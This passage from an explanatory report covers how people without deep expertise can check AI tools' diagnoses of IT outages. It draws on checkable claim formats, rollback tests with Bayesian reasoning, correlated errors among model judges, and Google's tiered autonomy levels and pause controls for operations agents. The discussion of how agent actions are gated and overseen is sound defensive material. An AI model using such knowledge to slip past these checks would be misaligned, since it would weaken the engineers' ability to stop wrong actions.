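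The last part is an *observation that would prove the claim false*, written as "This diagnosis is wrong if...". The recipient can look for it without understanding the mechanism, but it has to be something they can observe or ask a colleague to observe. "This is wrong if the problem continues after the repair" is a poor choice, because systems also recover after wrong diagnoses. A diagnosis that passes the check may still be wrong, but the check has a good chance of exposing a false one quickly.

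### The webhook diagnosis, rewritten

Here is an invented bad diagnosis of the webhook fault, in which a program that edits new pods cut their memory limit:

> nginx-thrift is crashing because of a memory leak. Its memory use keeps exceeding the 256Mi limit, so Kubernetes restarts it each time. The recommended fix is to raise the limit to 512Mi.

A conscientious recipient might look up the kill record and the template, and confirm that the pod ran out of memory and that the template specifies 256Mi. These checks don't reveal that the diagnosis is wrong, because both facts would be the same whether or not the program leaked.

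The table gives a correct diagnosis of the same fault in the checkable form.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | A webhook, probably `gatekeeper-mutating-webhook-configuration`, lowers the memory limit of new nginx-thrift pods from 256Mi to 16Mi, and they run out of memory. |
| Mechanism | The webhook edits each pod as Kubernetes creates it. The program needs more than 16Mi, so the operating system kills it. |
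| Path | Webhook edits new pod → pod gets 16Mi → program exceeds 16Mi → system kills it → Kubernetes restarts it |
| Evidence: template | **256Mi**, from `kubectl get deployment nginx-thrift -n social-network -o jsonpath='{.spec.template.spec.containers[*].resources.limits.memory}'` |
| Evidence: running pod | **16Mi**, from `kubectl get pod POD_NAME -n social-network -o jsonpath='{.spec.containers[*].resources.limits.memory}'` |
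| Strongest alternative | The program leaks memory. A leak would also end in out-of-memory kills, but it would leave the pod's limit at 256Mi. |
| Not examined | The Kubernetes audit log, which can record which webhook edited a pod; the program's memory use before the kills began |
| Wrong if | The running pod's limit is also 256Mi. |

The recipient now has to compare two numbers, the memory limit in the template and the limit on the pod. A leak increases the memory a program uses but cannot change the limit, so it does not explain why the pod has 16Mi. The recipient can also see that the pod did not receive the template's number, so it is doubtful that raising that number to 512Mi would fix the problem. If both numbers were 256Mi, the recipient would know that the new diagnosis was wrong and that a leak was again a possible cause.

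The comparison does not rule out that the program also has a leak, concealed by the low limit. The two numbers also don't identify the webhook, which is why the claim includes "probably" and the list of unexamined records includes the audit log. The diagnosis gives enough information to a manager deciding whether developers should spend the day searching for a leak, but not to an engineer who wants to switch off a company-wide security webhook.

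An engineer can run both queries, and a support worker can send them to someone who has access. A manager who only reads the table has to trust that the outputs are genuine, so it matters whether a program or a model put them there.

In the simulated control room, some students opened the right reading but could not report it correctly moments later. A form could also leave the two values blank and ask the recipient to run the queries and fill them in, which might help people who make this mistake. This would take another minute and has not been tested.

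### Four existing designs

Several systems present or record diagnoses in formats that include some of these parts. Most were designed for purposes other than helping non-experts, such as guiding or scoring a model, so how well these formats work for non-experts is a matter of judgement.

The pipeline that Su and colleagues built for SREGym numbers each piece of evidence. Its model, Jev, must classify the suspected component as the origin of the failure, a downstream victim or unrelated. If Jev classifies it as a victim, the pipeline follows the component's dependencies. If the evidence does not support the suspicion, the pipeline examines another candidate. Jev must also pick the numbered item that best shows the mechanism of the failure.

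In the webhook case, item E6 recorded that the pod had run out of memory. Item E10 listed the two limits and showed that a webhook's rules covered this pod. E6 fits every explanation of the crash, and Jev correctly chose E10. Jev could not have invented either item, because it writes no text.

A non-expert can look up the cited item and see whether it supports the claim or merely repeats the symptom. They can also ask why the component is a source of the problem rather than something affected by it, which would expose many diagnoses that blame the component reporting the problem. But they cannot tell whether the pipeline failed to collect something important, and they would not easily notice that a webhook whose rules cover a pod may not have edited it. The pipeline's repeated errors also showed that the format does not guarantee a correct answer.

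**Evidence graphs.** Wang and colleagues expressed the evidence needed for each Cloud-OpsBench case as a graph, which shows the combinations of facts that are sufficient. For the currency service that received no traffic, the requirement was

M₁ AND (M₄ OR (M₂ AND M₃)).

M₁ is the lack of traffic, M₂ is the labels that Kubernetes was looking for, and M₃ is the labels that the pods had. M₄ is a configuration file that shows both sets of labels, so an agent that reads it does not need M₂ and M₃ separately. On average, a case has three such facts and each fact has about three possible pieces of evidence. Two experienced auditors reviewed the graphs, and their review led to changes in 9.4% of them.

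If a tool showed such a graph as a checklist, a non-expert could see which facts had evidence and which were missing, and could compare the two sets of labels. A percentage would not show which facts were missing. For example, an agent that finds M₁ and M₂ but never looks at the pods' labels gets 75% for coverage, although it has only half of the comparison that settles the case.

A non-expert cannot judge whether the checklist contains the right facts. Wang and colleagues knew which graph applied to each case because they had planted the faults, but nobody knows this at the start of a real outage. A company could still write graphs for recurring faults, and a fault that matched none of them would at least be recognisable as new.

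Atlassian's system looks for connections across metrics, logs, traces and the map of service dependencies. It produces ranked hypotheses about where a failure began and how it spread, according to InfoQ. CNCF's *Automating root cause analysis at scale* (2026) presents the approach as a response to the overwhelming volume of telemetry from hundreds of connected services.

A ranked list of possible causes shows a non-expert that the leading one has alternatives, and they can ask why it ranks above the second. If the list shows how the failure spread, they can also check the order of events. They cannot tell whether the list includes the true cause, and a high rank may rest on correlation alone.

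A ranking is easier to check if it includes the reasons for rejecting the other candidates. Elastic, a search and monitoring company, describes a format in which every hypothesis has a status ("investigating", "dismissed" or "confirmed") and a reason. The format also separately lists gaps that the data could not fill. It has no field for the query behind a reason or for an observation that would refute the conclusion, although an agent could write either into the text. AWS describes an agent that tests its hypotheses against counter-evidence and keeps a journal of the whole investigation. The journal lets an expert reconstruct what happened, but few non-experts will read it during an outage.

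**Claims limited to the evidence.** The fourth design comes from share trading. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines an automated system whose recommendations performed badly for part of 2026 and then recovered strongly. Liu and Chen declined to name a cause because engineers had changed the code and settings during the same months, and no complete record linked each recommendation to the version that had produced it. They therefore could not conclude that one model had struggled in a difficult market.

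They separate four levels of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Applied to the webhook fault, these would be:

1. Outcome: the pod ran out of memory and restarted.
2. Difference from a stated reference: the pod's limit is 16Mi, while the template specifies 256Mi.
3. Responsible subsystem: something changes pods as Kubernetes creates them.
4. Cause: this webhook made the change, and the change caused the crashes.

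Liu and Chen test a claim against every history of events that is compatible with the records. The records settle the claim only if it is true in all of these histories or false in all of them. Suppose the records would look the same whether webhook A or webhook B had edited the pod. The pod has 16Mi in both histories, so the records settle the level 2 claim. They do not settle the claim that webhook A did it, because that is true in only one of the histories. An audit log entry that named webhook A would rule out the other history. But Liu and Chen point out that even a complete record of what happened does not prove what would have happened otherwise.

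A non-expert can compare the level of a claim with the evidence cited for it. If a diagnosis names a cause but cites only an outcome, a reader who knows nothing about Kubernetes can see the gap. Only an expert can judge whether the evidence rules out every other sequence of events. The scheme is still a proposal, and Liu and Chen have not yet tested it on new incidents.

Their case includes a mistake much like the advice to raise the template's limit. A language model reviewing the trading system proposed changing a date setting, but in the mode the system was using, that setting did not control what the change was meant to affect. The engineers skipped the proposal, according to their notes.

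### Making people look before they accept

A recipient can approve even a well-organised diagnosis without checking it. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt this, such as having people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which recognised that ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to give an answer first and could then revise it, had to click to see the advice, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

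The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between means in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Advice shown immediately | With a forcing step | Cohen's *d* | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | 0.36 | – |
| Chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 0.66 | 49% |

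The forcing steps helped, but people who had never seen the wrong advice still did much better. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people chose correctly 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing steps also made people follow correct advice less often, which would explain why the two figures are so close.

The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. People rated the versions with a forcing step as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also tended to like and trust the AI less in the versions where they did best when it was wrong. A company that picks the format its engineers prefer may therefore let more errors through.

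Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, too, only people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at choosing the whole replacement when the AI was wrong, though both groups got better at finding the right ingredient to remove.

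Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. One kind asked them to identify the assumptions behind a step, and the other asked what would happen if an important step changed or failed. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered what-if questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had answered no questions. Participants found a combination of both kinds most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce missed errors.

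A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, reversed the ranking and found that questions about assumptions lowered accuracy. It also reversed the difference between plans with and without errors. A coding mistake in one of the analyses could explain both reversals. Until someone resolves this, the experiment only weakly supports asking about assumptions, though in interviews the questions did prompt people to return to source material they had skipped.

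Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence in that first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for which of the two was right. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. But an engineer who has confidently written "memory leak" may well be harder to persuade when the AI correctly identifies the webhook as the cause.

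The delay is easier to avoid. If downtime costs $50,000 an hour, a 30-second wait costs about $420. But most agents take minutes to investigate, and the engineer can write down a first guess during that time. The guess can be short, and "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer.

An engineer's "I don't know" is worth recording before the diagnosis appears, because people rarely give that answer afterwards. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated such answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them override the AI more often. If an engineer writes "I don't know" before reading a diagnosis and "confirmed" two minutes later, a colleague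 can ask which observation changed the engineer's mind.

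## Testing a diagnosis by changing something

An engineer who wants better grounds for writing "confirmed" can change the system and watch what happens. Every diagnosis implies that removing the supposed cause will stop the failure. Checking that prediction takes much less expertise than checking the reasoning behind the diagnosis. In the webhook case, the bad advice was to raise the template's memory limit to 512Mi. A manager who doesn't know what a webhook is could see that the program kept crashing afterwards.

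Choosing the change still takes expertise. It has to be a discriminating test, one whose result depends on which of the competing causes is true. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* gives the example of an application that cannot reach its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database is refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal, and sending a test signal to the database server may rule out a network failure. But a signal sent from an engineer's laptop may fail only because a firewall blocks every machine except the application's.

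### One test, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs on 40 servers that share its traffic equally. A new release goes out at 14:00, and at 14:20 a fifth of checkouts start to fail. An AI tool's diagnosis is that the release caused the failures. The main alternative explanation is a fault at the company that processes card payments.

1. Write down the prediction and its deadline. "If the release is the cause, failures on the servers we roll back will fall from 20% to under 1% by 14:50 and stay there until 15:50." Add what the alternative predicts, which is that those servers will keep failing like the rest. With the numbers in writing, nobody can later count a small dip as a success.
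2. Choose the smallest reversible change that removes the supposed cause. Here, someone with permission returns four servers to the previous version, after saving any logs that a restart would erase.
3. Keep an untouched comparison group. The other servers stay on the new release and receive the same kind of traffic. A rollback also restarts the program, so it is worth restarting four more servers without changing their version and leaving 32 alone.
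4. Make the change, note the time, and change nothing else before the deadline.
5. Compare the groups with one another over the same minutes.
6. Record the prediction, the change and the result, even if the test failed. A clear failure saves the next shift from repeating it, and the notes help the team put everything back as it was.

Many people would skip the third step and compare the same servers before and after the change, which Google's *Canarying Releases* calls risky because so much changes with time alone. Comparing Sunday with Monday also compares weekend users with weekday users. The measurement must also start after the change, because ten minutes into a test, a chart of errors per hour still includes errors from before the change.

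The four servers also need enough traffic. If 20% of requests fail, 20 requests in a row would succeed by chance only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If 2% fail, 20 in a row would succeed 67% of the time, and it takes about 150 requests to bring that down to 5%.

In a severe outage, Google tells engineers to restore service before looking for the root cause. The team can still test the diagnosis by rolling back 38 servers and leaving two on the suspect release. If those two servers handle 5% of the traffic and fail 20% of their requests, about 1% of all requests will fail. If that is too many, the team can stop sending customer traffic to the two servers and keep them for examination.

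### Ways to remove a suspected cause

A rollback is often the quickest change to make, but it undoes every change in a release. If it works, the team knows that something in the release mattered but still has to find out what. Some releases also change the structure of a database, and rolling them back may lose data.

A feature flag is a setting that switches one part of a program on or off without a new release. Turning a flag off tests a narrower claim than a rollback does, often without a restart.

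With a partial rollout, the team first applies a proposed repair to a small share of the servers, called the canary. ACM Queue (2018) describes a Google service that automatically compares the canary with a control group to check whether the canary is "meaningfully worse". A team testing a repair needs to know instead whether the canary is meaningfully better. It should also check that the canary is healthy, because the canary can do better than the control group while both are failing.

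The safest place for a test is a copy of the system that no customer uses. The team reproduces the failure there, removes the suspected cause, and sees whether the failure stops. One method is to send a copy of live traffic to the test system and discard the replies. This can mislead if the two systems share a cache, because the cache then receives each request twice and seems to work better than it does. Invented traffic can also cause harm. For example, it could charge real credit cards on a billing system.

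Replaying the records of an old incident is more limited. The records show what happened after the repair that operators chose, but not what would have happened after a different one (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues, 2023, *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management*).

### Five tests at Roblox

During a 73-hour outage of the games platform Roblox in October 2021, engineers tested one diagnosis after another by changing the system. The failing component was Consul, a program that Roblox's services use to find one another. Its median time for writing data, normally under 300 milliseconds, had risen to 2 seconds. The table is based on Roblox's (2022) account.

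| Suspected cause | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A slow machine | Replaced one of Consul's servers | Still slow |
| Too much traffic | Moved most of Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores | Still about 2 seconds |
| Thousands of programs reconnecting at once | Cut Consul's workload, then restored it gradually | Good at first, unhealthy again ten hours later |
| The larger machines themselves | Went back to the smaller size | No improvement |
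| A new feature called streaming | Switched it off everywhere | 300 milliseconds |

Anyone who could read that one number could have judged most of these tests. But finding the fifth suspected cause took many hours of specialist work on debugging data. The timing even seemed to rule out streaming, because it had run at the same level for a day without trouble.

A test copy might not have helped, because HashiCorp, which makes Consul, had already tried streaming at a similar scale and seen no problem. The fault occurred only when there were many streams and they turned over rapidly. When a failure does not appear in a copy, the copy may lack the conditions that produce it.

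### How much a successful test should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a diagnosis is right after someone tests it by making a change. It needs three numbers: how likely the diagnosis was beforehand, how often the change would work if the diagnosis is right, and how often it would work if the diagnosis is wrong.

In the shop, suppose the team gives the bad release a probability of 0.6. A rollback clears the errors with probability 0.9 if the release is to blame and 0.3 if it is not. The rollback works, so the new probability is

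(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

Of 100 hypothetical incidents of this kind, the release caused 60. The table also includes a restart, which clears the errors in 90% of cases if the diagnosis is right and 80% if it is wrong.

| Test | Works, release to blame | Works, other cause | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 54 | 12 | 54 of 66, or 0.82 | 6 of 34, or 0.18 |
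| Restart | 54 | 32 | 54 of 86, or 0.63 | 6 of 14, or 0.43 |

The restart is as likely as the rollback to end a failure that the release caused. But if the restart works, belief that the release was the cause rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, because the restart would probably have worked even if the cause was something else.

Much of the 0.3 for the rollback comes from failures that end on their own or that any restart would clear. If the rolled-back servers recover while the comparison servers, both restarted and untouched, keep failing, neither explanation is plausible. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.05 when the diagnosis is wrong and still 0.9 when it is right. Belief in the diagnosis then rises to 0.54 / 0.56, or about 0.96.

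Few teams know these probabilities exactly, but past incidents give rough values, and the ratio between them matters most. In the SREGym tests by Clark and colleagues, the agents' repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a right diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one. For Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without noise, the rates were 89% and 62%, so a successful repair would raise belief in the diagnosis from 0.6 to only 0.69. With the weaker model Kimi K2.5, the rates were 68% and 22%, and belief would rise to 0.82.

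A fix by the agent that is better at repairs is therefore weaker evidence that its diagnosis was right, because that agent often succeeds without knowing the cause. With Sonnet, Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Someone told that an agent fixed the problem should ask how many repairs it tried.

### When a wrong diagnosis passes the test

Some failures come and go by themselves. On 18 November 2025, the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers were gradually updating a database, and a query that generated a configuration file every five minutes produced a faulty one only when it ran on an updated part. Someone who restarted a server just before a good file arrived would have seen the errors vanish and could easily have credited the restart.

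A restart can also hide a fault for a while. If a program leaks memory, restarting it clears the memory, but the leak begins again. The deadline in the written prediction has to leave enough time for the fault to return. In the Grafana incident, servers crashed about every 48 minutes, so half an hour without a crash would not have shown that a repair had worked. At Roblox, the third change had seemed to work for hours.

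Hamadanian and colleagues describe a similar relapse in an Amazon network service in Tokyo. Operators removed several network devices that had stopped forwarding traffic, but other devices then failed in the same way. The devices were failing because one customer's traffic triggered a defect in a protocol that operators had introduced months earlier. Disabling the protocol ended the outage.

If engineers make several changes at once and the system recovers, the recovery alone does not show which change fixed it. For its third test, Roblox switched off non-essential uses of Consul, cut services from hundreds of copies to a handful, and made health checks ten times less frequent. That was reasonable in an emergency, but if Consul had recovered for good, the engineers would have had to reverse the changes one at a time, watching for the failure to return, to find out which one had worked.

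The strongest way to confirm a diagnosis is to bring the failure back on purpose. If the shop's four servers recover on the old version, fail again on the new one and recover again on the old one, coincidence is very unlikely. Doing this on the live shop causes more failed checkouts, so it is better to run the test on a copy.

Finally, a change can work because it relieves several different problems, as extra servers may do after a lost cache.

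### When a right diagnosis fails the test

A failure can continue after its trigger is gone, as metastable failures in SREGym do. If a release has set off endless retries, rolling it back won't stop them, and a correct diagnosis that blamed the release will look wrong.

If the team suspects this, the 0.9 in the calculation is too high. Suppose a rollback would clear the errors only 40% of the time even if the release is to blame. After a failed rollback, belief falls to

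(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.36 / 0.64 ≈ 0.56.

With the original numbers it would have fallen to 0.18. Before dropping the diagnosis, the team can keep the rollback in place, briefly block traffic to break the loop, and then restore traffic slowly. A lasting recovery supports the diagnosis, but only weakly if blocking traffic might have fixed the problem without the rollback.

A second cause can also keep the failure going after the first is removed. Roblox's fourth diagnosis was partly right, since the larger machines did make the congestion in Consul worse, but going back to smaller ones did not help while streaming was still on.

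The comparison group can also affect the servers being tested. If the 36 servers on the bad release are overloading a database that all 40 use, the four rolled-back servers will stay slow. Google warns that groups that share infrastructure can harm each other this way. The team can repeat the test with servers that have their own database, or roll back all 40 and compare their speed before and after, which is weaker evidence.

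When a change doesn't fix the problem, the simplest explanation is that it never took effect. Somebody should confirm that the four servers are running the old version before ruling out the release as the cause. In the webhook case, this check would have shown that new pods still had 16Mi, which is a clue to the cause.

### Asking another model or another person

Asking another model for a second opinion puts nothing at risk, but agreement between leading models cannot replace a test because they share too many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

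If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, those errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, they would coincide in about 5% of cases, and the second judge would object to only about three of every eight errors the first makes.

More judges help less than their number suggests. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

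n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 for the three leading models, which makes them worth about 1.4. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were worth 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families carried roughly two votes' worth of information, and that going beyond five added almost nothing.

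Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

A vote among models cannot produce an answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17. On hard science questions, which had no answer options, just as root-cause diagnoses have none, every model tested failed on the same 12.7%.

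A model's prediction of a test result is no substitute for running the test. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. The models' predictions agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

A second model can still expose some errors if the recipient asks it about a claim and its reverse, as Gorbett and colleagues did with each model separately. A model that accepts both "the errors began before the release" and "the errors began after the release" must be wrong about one of them, and the recipient can notice this without technical knowledge. But a model that consistently gets the order backwards will pass this test.

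A colleague's opinion is more independent, and so more useful, if they see only the alert and the records and name a cause before reading the tool's diagnosis. None of the experiments above measured how often engineers make the same mistakes as models.

Disagreement about the cause is often the most useful result, because it gives the team two predictions to test. The recipient can ask each tool or colleague which single change would tell the two causes apart.

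### When no safe test exists

Sometimes every available change could do more harm than the failure, for instance by deleting data or charging customers twice. The team then has to rely on comparisons that already exist, such as a region that has not yet received the release or a group of customers who never had the feature.

Google describes investigating a customer's application that had become almost ten times slower and was using nearly four times as much processor capacity. Traffic had spiked, but only briefly, and the slowdown lasted for days. It had started on a Saturday, when nobody was changing the application or the systems it ran on, and the latest releases had finished days earlier, so a change seemed an unlikely cause. Other applications on the same infrastructure were fine, which made a general fault in the platform unlikely. A recipient with a calendar and a list of affected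 applications could have followed each step. The argument from timing is the weakest, because some changes take a day or more to cause trouble, as streaming did at Roblox.

If the cause is still uncertain, the team can choose an action that is acceptable under every remaining explanation. It can also write "unconfirmed" in the ticket and note which observation would settle the question. It should save the logs and measurements before they disappear.

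Roblox did much the same with a problem that remained after its engineers switched off streaming. Consul always has one server acting as leader, and some servers were still slow in that role. Nobody knew why, so the engineers kept those servers from staying leader and went on restoring the platform. HashiCorp found the cause in the following days. Each time a slow leader saved 16 kilobytes or less of new data, it also rewrote a 7.8-megabyte list of free disk space.

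## Deciding who may act and keeping the checks working

A team that marks a diagnosis "unconfirmed" in a ticket still has to decide what to do until someone can check it. Waiting for an expert prolongs the outage, but acting on a wrong diagnosis can make it worse. The choice depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right, how easily someone can undo the proposed step, and how many users a mistake would affect.

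### When to act on an unconfirmed diagnosis

Suppose a diagnosis has a 75% chance of being right and it would take 30 minutes to get an expert's answer. The recipient should act without waiting if

chance that the diagnosis is wrong × minutes lost by a wrong step < minutes lost by escalating.

If the recipient can undo a wrong step in 10 minutes, the expected loss is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes, far below the 30 minutes lost by escalating, so the recipient should act. If nobody can undo the step and a mistake would take 600 minutes to recover from, perhaps because staff would have to rebuild a database, the expected loss is 150 minutes and the recipient should escalate. The two options are equal when recovering from a wrong step takes 120 minutes. The irreversible step would be worth taking only if the diagnosis had a better than 95% chance of being right.

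The calculation omits the 30 minutes needed to call the expert if the recipient's reversible step fails. Including them raises the expected loss to 0.25 × 40 = 10 minutes, so acting is still better. For a new kind of fault, where the tool might be right only 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28 minutes, and trying the step first saves almost nothing. The probability should therefore come from the tool's measured record on similar incidents, not its stated confidence, which may be far too high.

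These minutes measure disruption to the whole service, so a wrong step that reaches only 5% of users counts as 30 minutes instead of 600, and the expected loss falls to 7.5 minutes. Acting is then the better choice under the formula, even if those users would permanently lose their data. A company therefore needs some limits that apply whatever the expected loss, as in this suggested set of rules.

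| | A mistake reaches few users | A mistake reaches most users |
|---|---|---|
| **Minutes to undo** | The recipient acts and records the change (restart one copy of a service) | The recipient tries the step on a small share of traffic first (switch off a feature) |
| **Hours to undo** | The on-call engineer acts after one discriminating test (move one customer to another database) | A second engineer checks the evidence first (move every customer) |
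| **No way to undo** | Someone acts only after confirming the cause and making a backup (delete one customer's damaged records) | Nobody acts until two people have confirmed the cause (delete a shared data store) |

One diagnosis can lead to actions in different cells. In the webhook case, exempting nginx-thrift affects one service, but switching the webhook off removes a security rule for every team.

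Some steps are harder to undo than they look. A restart can erase the evidence of what went wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes follow one another quickly, rolling back to an old version may also remove a security patch. In the Meta incident, people had already seen the data before the permissions were restored, and that could not be undone. Even a manager with no access to the system can do something irreversible by telling customers the wrong cause. The manager can instead confirm the outage and say that engineers are still investigating.

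### Google's rules for its own agents

Google gives an agent few permissions at first and adds more as the agent proves reliable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Investigate, approve and carry out every change |
| L1 | Monitors and investigates | Approve and carry out changes |
| L2 | Also carries out changes | Approve each plan first |
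| L3 | Also acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new situations and repairs with several steps |
| L4 | Manages the whole incident, and tries another repair if the first fails | Step in if they choose to |

To reach L3 or L4 for a particular kind of incident, an agent needs a sustained record of success, measured against repairs that human experts have verified. AI Operator, Google's agent for production alerts, works at L3 on minor incidents and at L2 on critical operations.

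The agent cannot change a live system directly. It sends each request to a separate control program, which checks that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. The program also does a dry run, which predicts the effects of a change without making it. Before it takes a group of machines out of service, it confirms that the others have enough capacity. Removing the same machines may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the busiest hour, so the program assesses the risk each time. If the risk is too high, it reduces an L3 request to L2 and refers it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere.

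These rules limit the damage a wrong diagnosis can do, but they don't reveal that it is wrong. In the webhook case, a dry run of the bad advice would show the template's limit rising to 512Mi, as intended, but not that new pods still get 16Mi. At L2, the last defence is an engineer who has to judge the plan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect people who review AI-written code line by line to tire and start "rubber-stamping" as the volume grows. Engineers who approve dozens of repairs a week could easily do the same.

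The paper reports how much time the tools save but not how often they are wrong. In a controlled comparison, giving on-call engineers a suggested cause shortened the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. A smaller company can copy the main safeguard without Google's resources by giving the agent read-only access and having a conventional program carry out a short list of permitted changes.

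### Losing the practice that checking requires

An engineer can only reject a bad plan if they know what a good one looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice that produces this knowledge. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is when the job is hardest. But operators learn by running the plant, and their skills fade when they stop. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have done so. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

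Palcuie has a similar worry about on-call work at Anthropic, and says he has not resolved it. He asks what an engineer has learned when Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. Junior engineers miss the easy incidents that would have prepared them for a major one the model cannot fix. Senior engineers get less feedback on their own decisions. They may also lose a reason to repair recurring faults, because the agent now deals with the alerts that used to wake them up. Palcuie used to have less experienced colleagues write the postmortem so that they would learn how the system worked, but Claude now writes the first draft.

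Google takes nearly the opposite position. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work cannot keep up with the systems. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and choose the cases for testing them. This argument is less convincing because the agents cannot handle everything. AI Operator escalates to a person when it cannot find the cause, so engineers get the hardest incidents when they have had little recent practice. Google's design principles, as Malesevic and Heiser list them, also require backup options and contingency plans for AI failures, and if the backup is manual, engineers need the skills to operate it.

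Recent evidence of skill loss comes from other kinds of work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

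Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who left the work to it. The experiment tested learning a new skill in a single short session, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have.

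Neither study involved incidents, but both make Bainbridge's and Palcuie's concern more plausible. A team could set aside some low-impact incidents for engineers to diagnose before they read the agent's answer. If four incidents a month each took 20 minutes longer, the practice would add 80 minutes of minor disruption.

### The competence shadow

Even an engineer who has kept all their skills may think of fewer possibilities after reading an AI's answer. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this effect in hazard analysis, where engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone. The "shadow" is whatever people fail to consider because they started from the AI's list. Siddique gives four reasons for it and assigns each an illustrative value:

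- People look mainly for the kinds of hazard the AI listed, which leaves 80% of the possibilities within reach.
- They spend most of their time checking the list, and only 30% looking for what it lacks.
- They doubt their own findings when the AI did not make them, and keep 70%.
- Managers see how fast the AI is and cut the available time to 60%.

The product of these values is about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone therefore finds only about 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of all hazards, the two together find

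0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68.

The engineer would have done better alone. By this formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself for the combination to match the engineer. Siddique puts this threshold at 74%, but at that value the formula gives a combined result of only 76%.

Siddique's model gives a much better result, 90%, if the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing. It gives 88% if three engineers and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. With one engineer, it would be 84%.

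None of the values was measured in safety engineers, and the result for working first depends heavily on having enough time. Siddique's 90% assumes the engineer keeps the full 85% ability. If the engineer also had only 60% of the time, and ability fell in proportion as it does elsewhere in the model, the combined result would be about 67%, no better than starting from the AI's list. On-call engineers are usually short of time. The model also counts missed hazards but not false ones, so it does not measure the damage from following a wrong diagnosis. The model justifies testing the order of work in a real team, but it does not show how large the effect would be.

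### Training with wrong diagnoses

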